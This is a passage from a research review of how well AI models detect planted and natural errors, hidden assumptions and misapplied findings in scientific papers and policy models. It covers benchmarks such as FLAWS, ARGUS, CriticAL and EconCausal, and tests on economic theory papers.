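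Retrieval gave no advantage in machine learning partly because anyone familiar with the field could spot 14 of the 45 planted citation errors, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper. In astrophysics, only 4 of 45 were as easy to spot. A report on a policy model is probably closer to the astrophysics case, or even harder to check, because it may cite a company's unpublished trial or a ministry's internal survey. The AI will not remember such a source and may be unable to download it.

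The severity of an error mattered less than one might expect, and the strongest systems found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. Among the general errors, reviewers caught typos more often than contradictions between the methods and the results, or references to evidence that appears nowhere in the paper. In machine learning, they caught 71% of typos and similar slips but 45% of the more serious group. Only outright contradictions and sweeping claims were caught more often than typos, at 81%. An AI that shows a decision-maker every misspelling may therefore have checked the argument less well.

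False positives were concentrated in the mathematics. Across the leading systems, 30% of the mathematical flags on clean astrophysics papers were false, and 67% on clean machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of the general flags. This is a problem for non-experts, who can check whether two sentences contradict each other but not whether an equation is wrong. The false-positive figures are also less reliable than the detection rates. A human who checked the detection verdicts for one paper agreed with the AI judges in 127 of 132 cases. Nobody checked the false positives in this way, and the AI judges often disagreed with each other about them.

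### Errors that break a paper's main claim

Most of these planted errors would not overturn a paper's conclusions. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 listed the main claims of recent machine-learning papers, then rewrote passages so that a claim no longer held. The rewritten text had to fit its surroundings, and a reader had to be able to detect the error from the paper alone. Five models then read the 713 altered papers, which had one planted error each, and quoted up to ten suspect passages from each paper in order of importance.

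GPT-5 did best. The ten passages it chose included the error in 39.1% of papers, its first three in 19.2%, and its first choice in 9.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each found the error in about 20% of papers with all ten passages. A minister who asked GPT-5 only for "the biggest problem with this model" would therefore have missed the fatal flaw about 91% of the time.

This result looks worse than it is for two reasons. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones are considerably stronger. Xi and colleagues also discarded easy errors, including any that the model that planted them could find when it read the altered paper afresh. Only about 5% of the errors GPT-5 wrote passed all the filters. GPT-5's score includes errors that it had planted and already failed to find once. It located 31% of those and 44% of the ones Gemini had planted. Because the errors were chosen for their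 difficulty, 39% is not an estimate of the share of fatal errors an AI would find in an ordinary report.

### Planted and natural errors

In papers, as in code, a planted error can be easier to find than a natural one. Whoever plants it usually changes one place and leaves the rest of the paper alone. In one of Zubeldia and colleagues' examples, the abstract has 140 dwarf galaxies while the text and a table still have 14. An analyst who misreads a source is more likely to carry the wrong number through the whole report, so that no second figure contradicts it. Authors and referees have also presumably removed many of the obvious natural errors before a paper is published.

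In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) looked for natural errors in 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. Their checker uses GPT-5 to list objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, then runs GPT-5 again to remove false positives. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

The researchers then examined all 316 flags on 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. To estimate recall, they had to use planted errors again, and the checker found 60% of the 90 they inserted into their own papers. If both rates held across the whole collection, the average paper would contain between six and seven mistakes. This is only a rough guess, because all 60 papers had at least one flag that the checker rated serious, and the recall figure has the usual weakness of planted errors.

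Nearly every published paper has mistakes, so a decision-maker learns very little when an AI finds some in a report. The decision-maker needs to know whether the mistakes affect the result, and the checker was fairly good at judging this. It marked 76 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as potentially substantive, meaning that they could change a result or mislead a reader. The human reviewers marked 86, including 62 of the checker's 76. An AI's opinion of which flags are serious is therefore worth having, though in this sample it missed more than a quarter of the mistakes that the reviewers considered serious.

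### Economic theory papers with known errors

Neither planting errors nor counting them shows how AI assistants handle a respected economic model with a deep mistake that experts have overlooked for years. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (Toda, 2026) tested this with four published theory papers. Toda, an economist at Emory University, had helped to identify or correct an error in each. In experiments reported in June 2026, he gave the papers to Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a Google model, usually Gemini 3.5 Flash, asked about the key result, and then pressed the assistants on the weak point where necessary.

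The clearest example is in a 1985 paper on asset bubbles by Jean Tirole, who later won the Nobel prize. In one proof, Tirole shows that a certain quantity shrinks to zero and concludes that the interest rate must settle at a particular level. This does not follow, because capital could fall to zero while the interest rate rises without limit. The paper had more than 2,000 citations when Toda and a co-author published the correction in May 2026.

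Every model first endorsed Tirole's result. Gemini defended it through several rounds of objections and changed its answer only when Toda uploaded the published correction. Claude acknowledged the gap after a few challenges but could not construct a valid counterexample. ChatGPT Pro first answered that the result was correct, although the printed proof was not fully rigorous. When Toda asked why the one statement implied the other, ChatGPT Pro replied that the implication did not hold, and after several more prompts it produced a counterexample with a complete proof. Toda had switched off its memory and web search, and its counterexample differed from the published one, so it probably had not just reproduced a memorized answer.

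Toda's conclusion that no model located a true error without substantial human guidance strictly holds only for Tirole's paper. In two of the other papers, ChatGPT Pro found the flaw in reply to the first question. In one of these, Narayana Kocherlakota's proof assumed that a sequence of numbers that never settles down must keep taking steps larger than some fixed size. ChatGPT Pro gave the counterexample sin(log(t + 1)), which swings between −1 and 1 forever, but more and more slowly. After a thousand periods, no step is larger than about 0.001. ChatGPT Pro then proved the original result in a different way, which Toda considers more elegant than the published correction.

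Corrections to both papers had been in print for years, so they may have been in the model's training data. In the first question, Toda also named the proposition to check, which someone who did not already suspect an error could not do. The fourth paper involved a dispute over whether a model's "bubble" meets the standard definition. Claude and ChatGPT Pro both immediately answered that it does not, but the question had already set out the issue.

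All four papers were flawed, which limits what we can learn from the conversations. An AI model that concedes after three objections looks perceptive if the objections are right, but without also testing correct proofs, we can't tell how often the same models would have abandoned a sound result under the same pressure.

Models newer than the ones Toda tested might well catch Tirole's error unaided. AI systems can do very advanced mathematics, and Toda mentions that an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. But people who give an AI a famous open problem tell it what to prove, whereas a reviewer has to decide which step of an accepted argument to doubt, so progress in solving open problems does not guarantee equal progress in finding errors. Repeating Toda's test with current models would be an easy way to check whether they catch the error.

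### Refine and the economics journals

Economics journals are already adopting AI review without such evidence. In August 2026, the American Economic Association's *Member Announcement* described a partnership with Refine, a commercial AI reviewer, to check papers that editors have invited authors to revise or are seriously considering. Society Speaks' *Solve for the (Refine) equilibrium* (2026) repeats Refine's own announcement that the Econometric Society uses it too. The journals use the AI after an expert editor has judged the paper promising, and the authors can answer each objection. A decision-maker has neither the editor's judgment nor the authors' answers.

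The evidence on how well Refine works comes mainly from its maker. Ben Golub, one of its founders, said that it found problems in at least a third of papers already refereed at top journals, according to a *Financial Times* column quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?*. No false alarm count or indication of how serious the problems were accompanies the figure. The figure is much lower than the 99% that Bianchi and colleagues report for AI papers, perhaps only because the two tools have different thresholds for what counts as a problem.

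Balsinde's *Modern AI For Economics Research* summarises a talk that Golub gave in December 2025. Golub rated Refine's reports above those of an average PhD student, but acknowledged that Refine often could not read tables and figures properly. If that is still true, it seriously limits Refine's ability to check a quantitative model, whose results are mostly in tables and figures.

Toda paid $50 for a Refine report on Tirole's paper. The report listed several issues, which he considered minor, and missed the real error. In the chat that followed, Refine acknowledged that the proof was incomplete and constructed a counterexample with few hints, though without all the details. An editor at *Econometrica* had also run Toda's correction through Refine, and Toda describes that report as sophisticated but partly wrong.

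### Agreement with expert reviewers

AI assistants have been tested differently on empirical economics, which is closer to most policy models than pure theory is. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science, and publishes the evaluations. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave 45 of these papers to GPT-5 Pro with the same rating guidelines the experts used. They told it to ignore the authors' names and institutions, since reputation can sway an AI model's verdict.

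GPT-5 Pro ranked the papers about as an additional expert would have. Its overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.44 with an individual expert's, after adjusting for the experts' average being less noisy than a single opinion. Two experts' ratings of the same paper had a correlation of 0.43. Neither correlation is high. The AI also gave ratings about six points higher than the experts did on a 100-point scale, and its ratings of the best and worst papers were closer to the middle. This is a drawback for a decision-maker who mainly wants to know which models are bad.

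A rating can also agree with the experts' for the wrong reasons, so Klotzbücher and colleagues compared the written criticisms for a smaller group of 14 papers, this time using GPT-5.2 Pro. It raised nearly all the concerns that the experts shared on some papers, but missed important ones on others. The researchers also used GPT-5.2 Pro to judge which criticisms matched, so the model was in effect evaluating its own output.

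Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI agents. On a measure that combined correctness, significance and supporting evidence, an agent running GPT-5.2 scored 60%, and the best human reviewer of each paper scored 48%. The AI agents made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About three-quarters of the submissions included source code, so the agents often had more to work with than the written paper.

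These scientists were judging naturally occurring flaws, and their ratings suggest that overlap with human reviews is a poor measure of an AI reviewer. A single AI agent raised 27% of the points in a given human review, and another human reviewer raised 26%. About a quarter of the AI's points appeared in no human review. An AI that repeats only a third of an expert's objections, as in the study of students' projects described earlier, may therefore do no worse than a second expert.

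Most of the AI agents' incorrect criticisms arose because the agents did not know a subfield's methodological conventions, lost track of material spread across long documents, or treated minor issues as serious. An editor in the field would recognise many of these mistakes, but a health minister reading a critique of an epidemic model probably would not.

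## Bringing hidden assumptions to light

An AI only has to compare numbers on the page to notice that a cut from 13 hours to 6 minutes is not a 200-fold speedup. A structural assumption is harder to catch because nothing on the page is wrong. In the vaccination example, every number behind the 74% can be correct, and the report may not mention that the formula assumes everyone mixes equally. A critic has to think of an alternative, such as a community that keeps to itself and mostly refuses the vaccine, and then work out whether it would change the answer.

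Asking modellers what they assumed may not help much. A model can take years to build, and according to *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023), the people who build it may forget their assumptions along the way.

### The human checklist

The standard technical check is sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst varies the inputs to see which ones change the output most. It covers only what the analyst decides to vary. An analyst can try an R0 of 2 or 6 in the vaccination formula, but the formula has no input for who mixes with whom. Lo Piano and colleagues add that most analysts in public health economics vary one input at a time, which misses combined effects. Reinhart and Rogoff's average, for example, fell sharply only when the missing years were combined with the equal weighting.

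Andrea Saltelli and Silvio Funtowicz extended this technique into sensitivity auditing, a checklist of seven rules for models that inform policy. The auditor looks for mathematics used to impress, unstated assumptions, and uncertainty that the modellers have exaggerated or played down. The other rules are to find the sensitive assumptions before an opponent does, make the model transparent, ask whether it answers the right question, and carry out a thorough sensitivity analysis. The European Commission recommends the method.

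Lo Piano and colleagues apply the checklist to a 2016 study of how to feed the world in 2050, which projected that the world would need 438 million fewer hectares of farmland. The study assumed that crop yields would keep rising steadily, although soil erodes and becomes exhausted, and that many adults would switch to a diet with fewer calories. Both assumptions made the plan look easier. Lo Piano and colleagues also note that estimates of today's farmland are uncertain by about 20%, so a projection to the nearest million hectares is far too precise.

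Finding the assumption about yields took some knowledge of soil, which a reader could not have learned from the study's arithmetic. Language models are trained on text from many fields, so they might be good at finding such assumptions, but researchers appear not to have tested one on the full checklist. The closest experiments use a narrower list, written by people who already know what tends to go wrong with one type of model.

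### Eleven assumptions behind a policy evaluation

*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ARGUS that checks difference-in-differences studies against eleven items. Some are assumptions about the world: that outcomes in the treated and comparison groups would have moved in parallel without the policy, that nobody reacted before the policy began, that it did not affect the comparison group, and that no other policy arrived at the same time. The rest concern choices in the analysis, such as which years it covers and how it measures the outcome.

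Early reactions to a policy show why a list is useful. Suppose a government announces a carbon price in 2018 and introduces it in 2020. Factories start preparing at once, so their emissions fall from 100 units to 90 by 2019 and 85 by 2021, while emissions elsewhere stay the same. An analyst who takes 2019 as the "before" year will conclude that the policy cut emissions by 5 units, when it cut them by 15. The arithmetic is correct, and the only clue is the gap between the announcement and the introduction, which a reader would probably ignore unless somebody had told them to look for it.

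For each item, the list states what must be true, what a reader should be able to observe if it is, and what evidence a credible paper would report. ARGUS then takes the same steps every time:

1. A simple program searches the paper for a fixed set of terms, such as "pre-trend" and "event study", and keeps up to four sections or captions that match best.
2. A language model labels each of these passages as highly relevant, partly relevant or irrelevant to the assumption.
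3. If all the passages are irrelevant, ARGUS abstains and records the risk as "unknown".
4. Otherwise, the language model judges whether the evidence is adequate. It rates the risk as low, medium or high and cites the passages behind its rating.

The rating reflects the evidence in the paper, not whether the policy worked. A paper with excellent evidence of parallel trends before the policy would get a low rating on that item, even if a new employer in the treated towns later made the trends diverge. ARGUS might still catch this under the item for other policies or events at the time, but only if the paper mentions the employer.

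To test the system, Zhang and colleagues wrote a short artificial study that had adequate evidence for all eleven items. They then made eleven copies, each with one flaw. In some copies they deleted the section containing the evidence, and in others they rewrote a section to describe a bad design in ordinary prose. They compared ARGUS with three simpler methods, using GPT-4o wherever a method needed a language model.

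| Method | Calls to the language model | Flaws detected, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0 | 2 (18%) |
| A single prompt about all eleven items | 1 | 9 (82%) |
| One question per item, each with the whole study | 11 | 11 (100%) |
| Full ARGUS pipeline | up to 22 | 8 (73%) |

None of the methods flagged a problem in the unaltered study. The keyword search did badly because a flawed study uses much the same vocabulary as a sound one. The full pipeline did worse than the two simpler uses of GPT-4o because of its search step. In all three of its misses, Zhang and colleagues had deleted the evidence, so the search found nothing and ARGUS abstained. GPT-4o could detect that the evidence was missing when it was given the whole study.

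A decision-maker's adviser can easily copy the method that worked best, which was to attach the whole report and ask about one assumption at a time. The adviser still needs a list of assumptions to ask about. Textbooks and review articles provide one for a common method such as difference-in-differences, but there may be no list for a ministry's own forecasting model.

The advantage of separate questions is uncertain. Separate questions caught 29 of a larger set of 33 flaws in the same artificial study, while a single prompt caught 24 and the full pipeline caught about 25. These differences could be due to chance.

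Stronger models do not necessarily solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4.8 in place of GPT-4o, ARGUS caught all 22 flaws that consisted of rewritten text. But it also rated nine of the eleven items in the unaltered study as medium or high risk, compared with only one when it used GPT-4o. Some of Claude's objections may have been reasonable, since the evidence in such a short study is bound to be thin. Even so, a reader given these ratings would have had little chance of telling the flawed copies from the original.

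### What happened on real papers

Zhang and colleagues also ran ARGUS with GPT-4o on 26 real economics papers, and it abstained on about 40% of the assessments. For five of the papers, two people who had not helped to build ARGUS rated the same eleven items without seeing its answers, then resolved their disagreements. ARGUS abstained on 22 of these 55 assessments, although both people had found relevant evidence for 19 of the 22. It rated the risk higher than they did on 25 of the 33 assessments it completed, and never lower. It rated 24 items as high risk, while the human raters gave only two that rating.

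The search step also caused most of this severity. A long paper almost always has a section that shares a few words with the assumption, so the search returns a passage that is only loosely related. The language model finds no proper evidence there, reports the evidence as missing and, as instructed, treats that as high risk, even though the evidence may appear ten pages later.

Zhang and colleagues tried a simple correction, which lowers a high rating to medium whenever the search has found only partly relevant passages. Exact agreement with the human raters rose from 8 of the 33 assessments to 25. But the human raters had chosen "medium" for 26 of the 33, so rating everything medium would have matched them on one more assessment than the correction did.

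An AI that reads the whole paper avoids the search problem, but it may also stop admitting when it doesn't know something. When GPT-4o read the real papers in full and was allowed to answer "unknown", it did so only once in 275 assessments. Nobody has checked whether its other 274 answers were right. An "unknown" could be more useful to a minister than a confident guess, because the minister's staff would then know what to ask the presenter.

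### Anticipating NICE's critics

Cost-effectiveness models allow a more realistic test, because the EAG's reports list the assumptions that independent experts challenged in a real decision. ConnectHEOR, the London consultancy whose spreadsheet agent was described earlier, presented two such tests in November 2026. Both are reported in short conference abstracts, and the firm built the systems it evaluated.

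The first study, *Mock EAG-Style Reviews Using Generative AI to Anticipate HTA Critique* by Irfan, Srivastava and colleagues, used GPT-5.4 to criticise a company's submission for lorlatinib, a lung cancer drug. The system planned its critique from the tables of contents of example reports. It then wrote the critique section by section, using only facts from the matching part of the submission, and drew up a list of key issues. The researchers chose an appraisal published after GPT-5.4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the EAG's report.

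The AI raised 19 issues, and 12 of them matched issues in the EAG's report, which had 14. Irfan and colleagues judged four of the others valid and three false positives. One key issue was that too few patients had died during the trial to show how much longer the drug helps people live. Another was that the comparison with rival treatments was indirect and weak. The critique took less than two hours to produce, and the researchers found no invented trials or numbers in it.

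Matching 12 of 14 issues is a very high rate. In the study of *Nature* papers described in the previous section, one human reviewer raised only 26% of another's points. The AI may be very good, or the issues in a cancer appraisal may be easy to predict. EAG reports follow a fixed structure, and immature survival data are a familiar problem with new cancer drugs. Irfan and colleagues did not test how many of the 14 issues a standard list of objections would have matched without anybody reading the submission. They also don't report who decided whether two issues matched. The study covered only one appraisal, so the result could easily be much better or worse for the next drug.

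The second test was about scenario analyses, which recalculate a model under a different assumption. The drug in the first section cost £20,000 per QALY if its benefit outlasted the trial and £60,000 if it did not. If half of the later benefit remained, the drug would add 0.6 QALYs and cost £30,000 per QALY, the most the health service would pay. A company that wants its drug approved has a reason to present only the £20,000 figure. If it does, the EAG may calculate the others itself.

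Srivastava, Irfan and Swami, in *The Scenario Analyses You Forgot Are the Ones the EAG Runs*, collected the scenarios that EAGs had added in completed appraisals of cancer drugs. They then gave an AI the companies' models and evidence, and asked it to propose missing scenarios. It found most of the ones the EAGs had added, and did best on recurring topics, such as how long patients survive after the trial ends, how quickly a drug's effect fades, and how long treatment lasts. Two senior health economists assessed the proposals, which included eight valid scenarios that neither the company nor the EAG had considered.

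The AI was weaker where the need for a scenario depended on clinical judgement from outside the submission. For instance, a cancer specialist might know that few patients in England go on to receive the second drug that the model assumes they will get, but the AI may find nothing in the company's documents to suggest this. Such gaps are a problem for decision-makers because a general reader is also least likely to think of these objections.

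The abstract gives no figure for "most", so the AI may have missed a tenth of the scenarios or nearly half. It also doesn't mention any precaution against the AI having already seen the EAG reports, which NICE publishes. Still, scenarios are a particularly useful form of criticism. A calculation showing that the cost would rise from £20,000 to £30,000 if a drug's effect faded helps a minister much more than a remark that the effect might fade.

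### From a suspicion to a test

Language models can produce endless plausible alternatives to a quantitative model's assumptions, but those alternatives may be false. If data are available and the quantitative model can generate artificial data, an AI can sometimes check whether an assumption it suspects is wrong. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) automates this check. A language model reads the quantitative model's code and a description of the data, then proposes a statistic that should look odd if one of the assumptions is false. The quantitative model simulates many datasets, and an ordinary program compares the statistic in the real data with its values in the simulated ones.

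Suppose an epidemic model predicts an average of six cases next week in each of ten equally large towns, and treats the cases as independent of each other. The number of cases in a town then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The actual numbers turn out to be

2, 0, 15, 3, 1, 22, 4, 0, 9, 4

The total is 60, exactly as the model predicted, so a minister who saw only the total would be satisfied with the model. But an AI that suspects clustering might suggest checking the ratio of the variance to the mean. Here the variance is about 53 and the mean is 6, so the ratio is 8.8. If the model is used to simulate the same week 1,000 times, about 950 of the ratios will be between 0.3 and 2.1. Almost certainly none will reach 8.8, so the real cases are far more clustered than the model allows.

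The clustering could matter a great deal for the decision. If every case needs a hospital bed and each town has 12 beds, the model implies that a given town has less than a 1% chance of running out, but two of the ten towns ran out in the first week. The test does not explain the clustering, and each possible cause calls for a different repair to the model. A few people may have infected many others, some towns may be at higher risk, or clinics may have reported several weeks' cases at once.

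An AI that tries enough statistics will eventually find one that looks odd by chance. Li and colleagues had their AI propose 24 statistics. If the 24 tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a good model would fail at least one of them 71% of the time. They therefore used a stricter threshold, which for 24 tests means counting a result only if it would occur by chance less than about once in 500 times. In their experiments on artificial data, this kept the false alarm rate close to the level they had chosen.

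The researchers also compared CriticAL with simply asking a language model for criticism. They invented data on radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. The radon level depended on the local uranium and the floor where it was measured, and the data included two irrelevant columns as distractions. The statistical model left out the floor. Five of CriticAL's 20 criticisms passed the significance test, and four of those correctly identified the missing floor. The language model without the test gave more general advice, and when a second AI followed this advice, it often also added the irrelevant columns to the model.

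CriticAL can only test assumptions against data that somebody has already collected. It could not have tested whether a drug keeps working after the trial, because nobody has data from those years. It also requires a working model and the original data, so a decision-maker who has only the report cannot use it.

Even with data, a comparison of models may be inconclusive. In *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026), a language model proposed possible structures for an epidemic model, and a statistical method chose between them using ten noisy observations. In one set of ten runs, the true model had a delay between catching the disease and becoming infectious. The method identified the delay in five runs and mostly favoured models without it in the other five, because the two kinds of model produced very similar curves.

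More powerful statistical methods may help. In *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026) train a neural network on simulated outbreaks to estimate how probable a real outbreak is under a given model. If the real outbreak is less probable than nearly all the simulated ones, the model is probably wrong. They used the method to compare several explanations of why people caught influenza again in a historic multi-wave epidemic. The method doesn't use a language model, so a person still has to propose the explanations, but an AI assistant could perhaps do this.

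### Tests on epidemic models

Researchers have tested whether an AI can read the assumptions that modellers state openly, but they appear not to have planted a false structural assumption in an epidemic model and counted how often an AI notices it. Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*, gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the papers on 536 COVID-19 models that simulate individual people. Across all the details the researchers asked for, including whether a paper clearly stated its assumptions and limitations, GPT-4.1's answers matched those of human reviewers about 78% of the time and GPT-5's about 82%. Both did worse on the more complex or subjective details.

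Identifying the assumptions themselves seems to be harder. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) compared records of published models of Ebola, Lassa fever, SARS and Zika made by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with those made by epidemiologists. The AI named the right type of model 77% to 89% of the time, depending on the disease. It recorded only 39% to 52% of the assumptions that the epidemiologists had recorded, and only 21% to 31% of the assumptions it listed matched theirs. Newer AI models would probably do better, but an AI that misses about half of the stated assumptions seems unlikely to be good at finding unstated ones.

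The most direct evidence concerns an assumption that a good fit to the data often hides. Early in an outbreak, 1,000 reported cases could be half of 2,000 infections or a tenth of 10,000. Both possibilities match the reported cases perfectly. But if 20 people have died, the disease kills 1% of those infected in the first scenario and 0.2% in the second. A modeller who has no other data and presents either rate as an estimate has assumed how many infections go unreported.

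Jang, Candan and Chowell (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for parameter-level structural identifiability classification*, tested whether language models can recognise this problem from a model's equations. They took 88 versions of published epidemic models, with 696 unknown quantities in total. The AI had to decide whether perfect data would determine each quantity uniquely, narrow it to a few possible values, or leave it undetermined. The correct answers came from published analyses or specialised mathematical software.

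GPT-5.5 Instant did best among the systems that completed every run, with 88.7% of its answers correct. Answering every time that the quantity had a unique value would have scored 69%. The average model had eight unknown quantities, so GPT-5.5 made nearly one mistake per model, and accuracy fell as the number of unknowns rose. Jang and colleagues conclude that people can use such answers to decide what to check, but not to certify a model. They had instructed the AI to work from the equations alone, without tools. An agent that could run the mathematical software might do considerably better, provided it entered the equations correctly.

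## Recognising when a model is applied to the wrong setting

A model's assumptions can fail when it is used outside the setting it was built for. Suppose researchers study a subsidy of €5,000 for each unemployed person a firm hires, in a region with 12% unemployment. They find that firms would have hired 40 of every 100 subsidised people anyway, so the subsidy creates 60 jobs at about €8,300 each. Ten years later, unemployment is 4% and firms hire nearly everyone who applies. If they would now have hired 90 of the 100 anyway, each new job costs €50,000. If a consultant uses the old figure in a new proposal, a critic who checks only the arithmetic and the source will find nothing wrong, because the study was sound and the figure was copied correctly.

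Moving a result to another population or institution carries the same risk. For example, a minimum wage may do little where nobody enforces it. *In praise of foxy scholars* (2014) warns that social scientists easily become attached to one model and fail to notice when changed circumstances require a different one. The vaccination example involved a similar mistake, because a correct figure for protection against illness went into a formula that needed protection against transmission.

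### Chameleon models

Some models are applied to the real world even though the setting they describe never existed. In *Camaleones*, the Spanish version of an essay on the misuse of theory in finance and economics, Pfleiderer (2014) uses the term "bookshelf model" for a model that shows only that certain results follow from certain assumptions. There is nothing wrong with such a model, but before anyone uses it to make policy, they should ask whether its assumptions fit what we already know and whether it omits something important. Pfleiderer calls this the real-world filter. A model becomes a chameleon when its users avoid the filter. They present its conclusion as a fact about the world, but when somebody questions the assumptions, they reply that it is only a theoretical model and that all models simplify.

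Applying a model to the wrong setting often starts with a shorthand. *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) quotes a passage describing how people write "Q shows that X" and leave out that X follows only under Q's assumptions. Others then treat X as "innocent until proven guilty".

Pfleiderer's main example is a 2012 paper by Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz, "Why High Leverage Is Optimal for Banks". Leverage means funding a bank mostly with borrowed money, such as deposits, rather than shareholders' money. The model leaves out taxes, deposit insurance and managers' conflicts of interest, and its main result assumes that the bank's assets carry no risk. Under these assumptions, the bank should fund itself entirely with deposits. But shareholders' money, or capital, serves to absorb losses, and a bank with riskless assets has no losses to absorb. If a real bank with €100 million of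 loans and €100 million of deposits loses 3% of its loans, it can no longer repay all its depositors. In 2013, *The Economist* nevertheless cited the result in an article arguing that it is not always wise to make banks hold more capital.

Sometimes one fact from outside the model is enough to apply the filter. In a theory by Douglas Diamond and Raghuram Rajan, fragile funding stops bank managers from threatening to quit work unless they get better terms, because the threat would set off a run by depositors. Pfleiderer points out that JP Morgan lost $6.2 billion on bad trades in 2012 without a run. So fear of a run cannot be what stops its chief executive from demanding an extra $6.2 billion in bonuses.

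Not all economists accept the filter. Milton Friedman argued that we should judge a model by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, reply to Pfleiderer that economists should test dubious models rigorously against data wherever possible rather than reject them in advance. Pfleiderer's answer to this kind of argument is that decisive tests are rare in economics because they need natural experiments that seldom occur. A minister who has to decide by next month is even less likely to get such a test, so the filter is usually the only check available. Its weakness is that it depends on what the critic already believes, which is a problem if the critic is an AI with slanted beliefs.

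### Carrying a finding from one setting to another

Researchers appear not to have tested whether an AI can recognise a chameleon. The closest large experiment is about empirical findings. For *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) used AI to extract 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers published in leading economics and finance journals. Each finding has a cause, an outcome, a short description of the setting, and the direction of the effect (positive, negative, not statistically significant, or mixed). Three economics professors checked a sample and approved 87% of the findings in it that had passed the AI filters.

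The researchers gave 19 language models three tasks. In the first, the AI read about a setting and predicted the direction of an effect there. The best models were right about 84% of the time. In the second, the AI also saw a related study's finding from a different setting. For example, it might read how a larger subsidy affected insurance take-up in a field experiment in Jiangxi, China, and then predict the effect on an American exchange for subsidised insurance. The third task was the same as the second, except that the researchers had secretly changed the direction of the related study's finding to a false one.

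The second task is the most relevant here, because an AI is in a similar position when a presenter cites a study from elsewhere. The task had 415 pairs of findings, with each pair covering two settings. The findings had the same direction in 291 pairs and different directions in the other 124. The table shows the average accuracy of the 19 models with and without the first finding. The last row shows the score from always copying the first finding's direction.

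| What the AI saw | Settings agree | Settings disagree | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new setting only | 83.32% | 55.81% | 75.10% |
| The new setting and an unrelated finding | 79.42% | 51.83% | 71.18% |
| The new setting and the related finding | 87.74% | 44.27% | 74.75% |
| No AI, always copying the related finding | 100% | 0% | 70.12% |

The AI's overall accuracy was 74.75%, only 4.75 percentage points above what it would have scored by copying the first study's direction every time. Seeing the related finding helped when the settings agreed but lowered accuracy by 11.54 points when they disagreed. An unrelated finding lowered accuracy by about four points, so the distraction of extra text can explain only about that much of the loss. When the settings disagreed, the AI repeated the first study's direction about as often as it gave the right answer (44.06% against 44.27%). The loss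 was larger, at 17 points, in the 50 pairs where a positive effect became negative or the reverse.

The average covers models that differ widely in accuracy, including some very small and old ones. Where the settings disagreed, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 81% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 66%, GPT-5.2 48%, and the small open model Qwen3 8B only 14%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model from the same family as Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 58% of the time. Models newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro may do better.

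Memorisation could account for some of Gemini's lead. In a separate check, Gemini correctly named the underlying paper's title, journal and an author for 53 of 68 questions from the first task. Lee and colleagues found no reliable link between naming the paper and answering correctly, but a model can also reproduce a memorised result without being able to identify its source. On 101 pairs whose second paper came out after August 2025, Gemini's overall accuracy was still high at 82%, down from 91%. Lee and colleagues do not report its accuracy on the newer pairs where the settings disagreed.

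Obvious remedies had little effect. Telling the AI to treat the first finding as background and judge by the new setting left the overall pattern unchanged. Lengthening the descriptions of the settings from 100 to 300 words raised accuracy by less than one point. More reasoning did not reliably help, and it sometimes worsened performance on the task with false findings.

### Findings of no effect

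The AI models did worst when a study had found no significant effect. Across the tasks, they recognised only 19% of these null results, compared with 78% of positive effects. An assistant that tends to answer that a policy has an effect is a poor guide to a programme that may not work.

The habit may come partly from the literature. *The Null Result Penalty* reports an experiment in which economists rated studies that found no significant effect as lower in quality and less publishable than otherwise identical studies with significant results. The penalty was larger when experts had predicted a big effect. If such studies are harder to publish, fewer of them end up in a language model's training data. A study may also find no significant effect because it was too small to detect one, which is hard to predict from a description of the setting.

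The models also seldom answer "unknown" when a question leaves out the setting. Lee and colleagues removed the description of the setting from the first task's questions and added "unknown" as a possible answer. GPT-4o, by now an old model, chose it for 7% of the economics questions and 9% of the finance questions. Without being told where or when, a careful economist would presumably choose it more often for questions such as whether a minimum wage reduces employment.

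### Predicting a result and giving a warning

For comparison, three economists answered ten questions from each task. On the second task they were right 70.0% of the time, and the commercial AI models averaged 68.9% on the same questions. On questions where the settings disagreed, the economists scored 47% and the AI models 36%. On the task with false findings, the economists scored 23% and the AI models 50%. Thirty answers per task are far too few to say who is better, and two of the three economists co-wrote the study. But the scores suggest that the questions are hard for anyone who has only a short description of each setting.

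A critic does not have to answer such questions. In the hiring subsidy example, a useful critic would point out that the original region had 12% unemployment, that firms now hire most applicants anyway, and that the cost per job could therefore be much higher. The critic can give that warning without knowing the true cost. An AI might be good at noticing how a new setting differs even if it fails to predict the result there. But an AI that predicts every result correctly may never mention the difference unless somebody asks.

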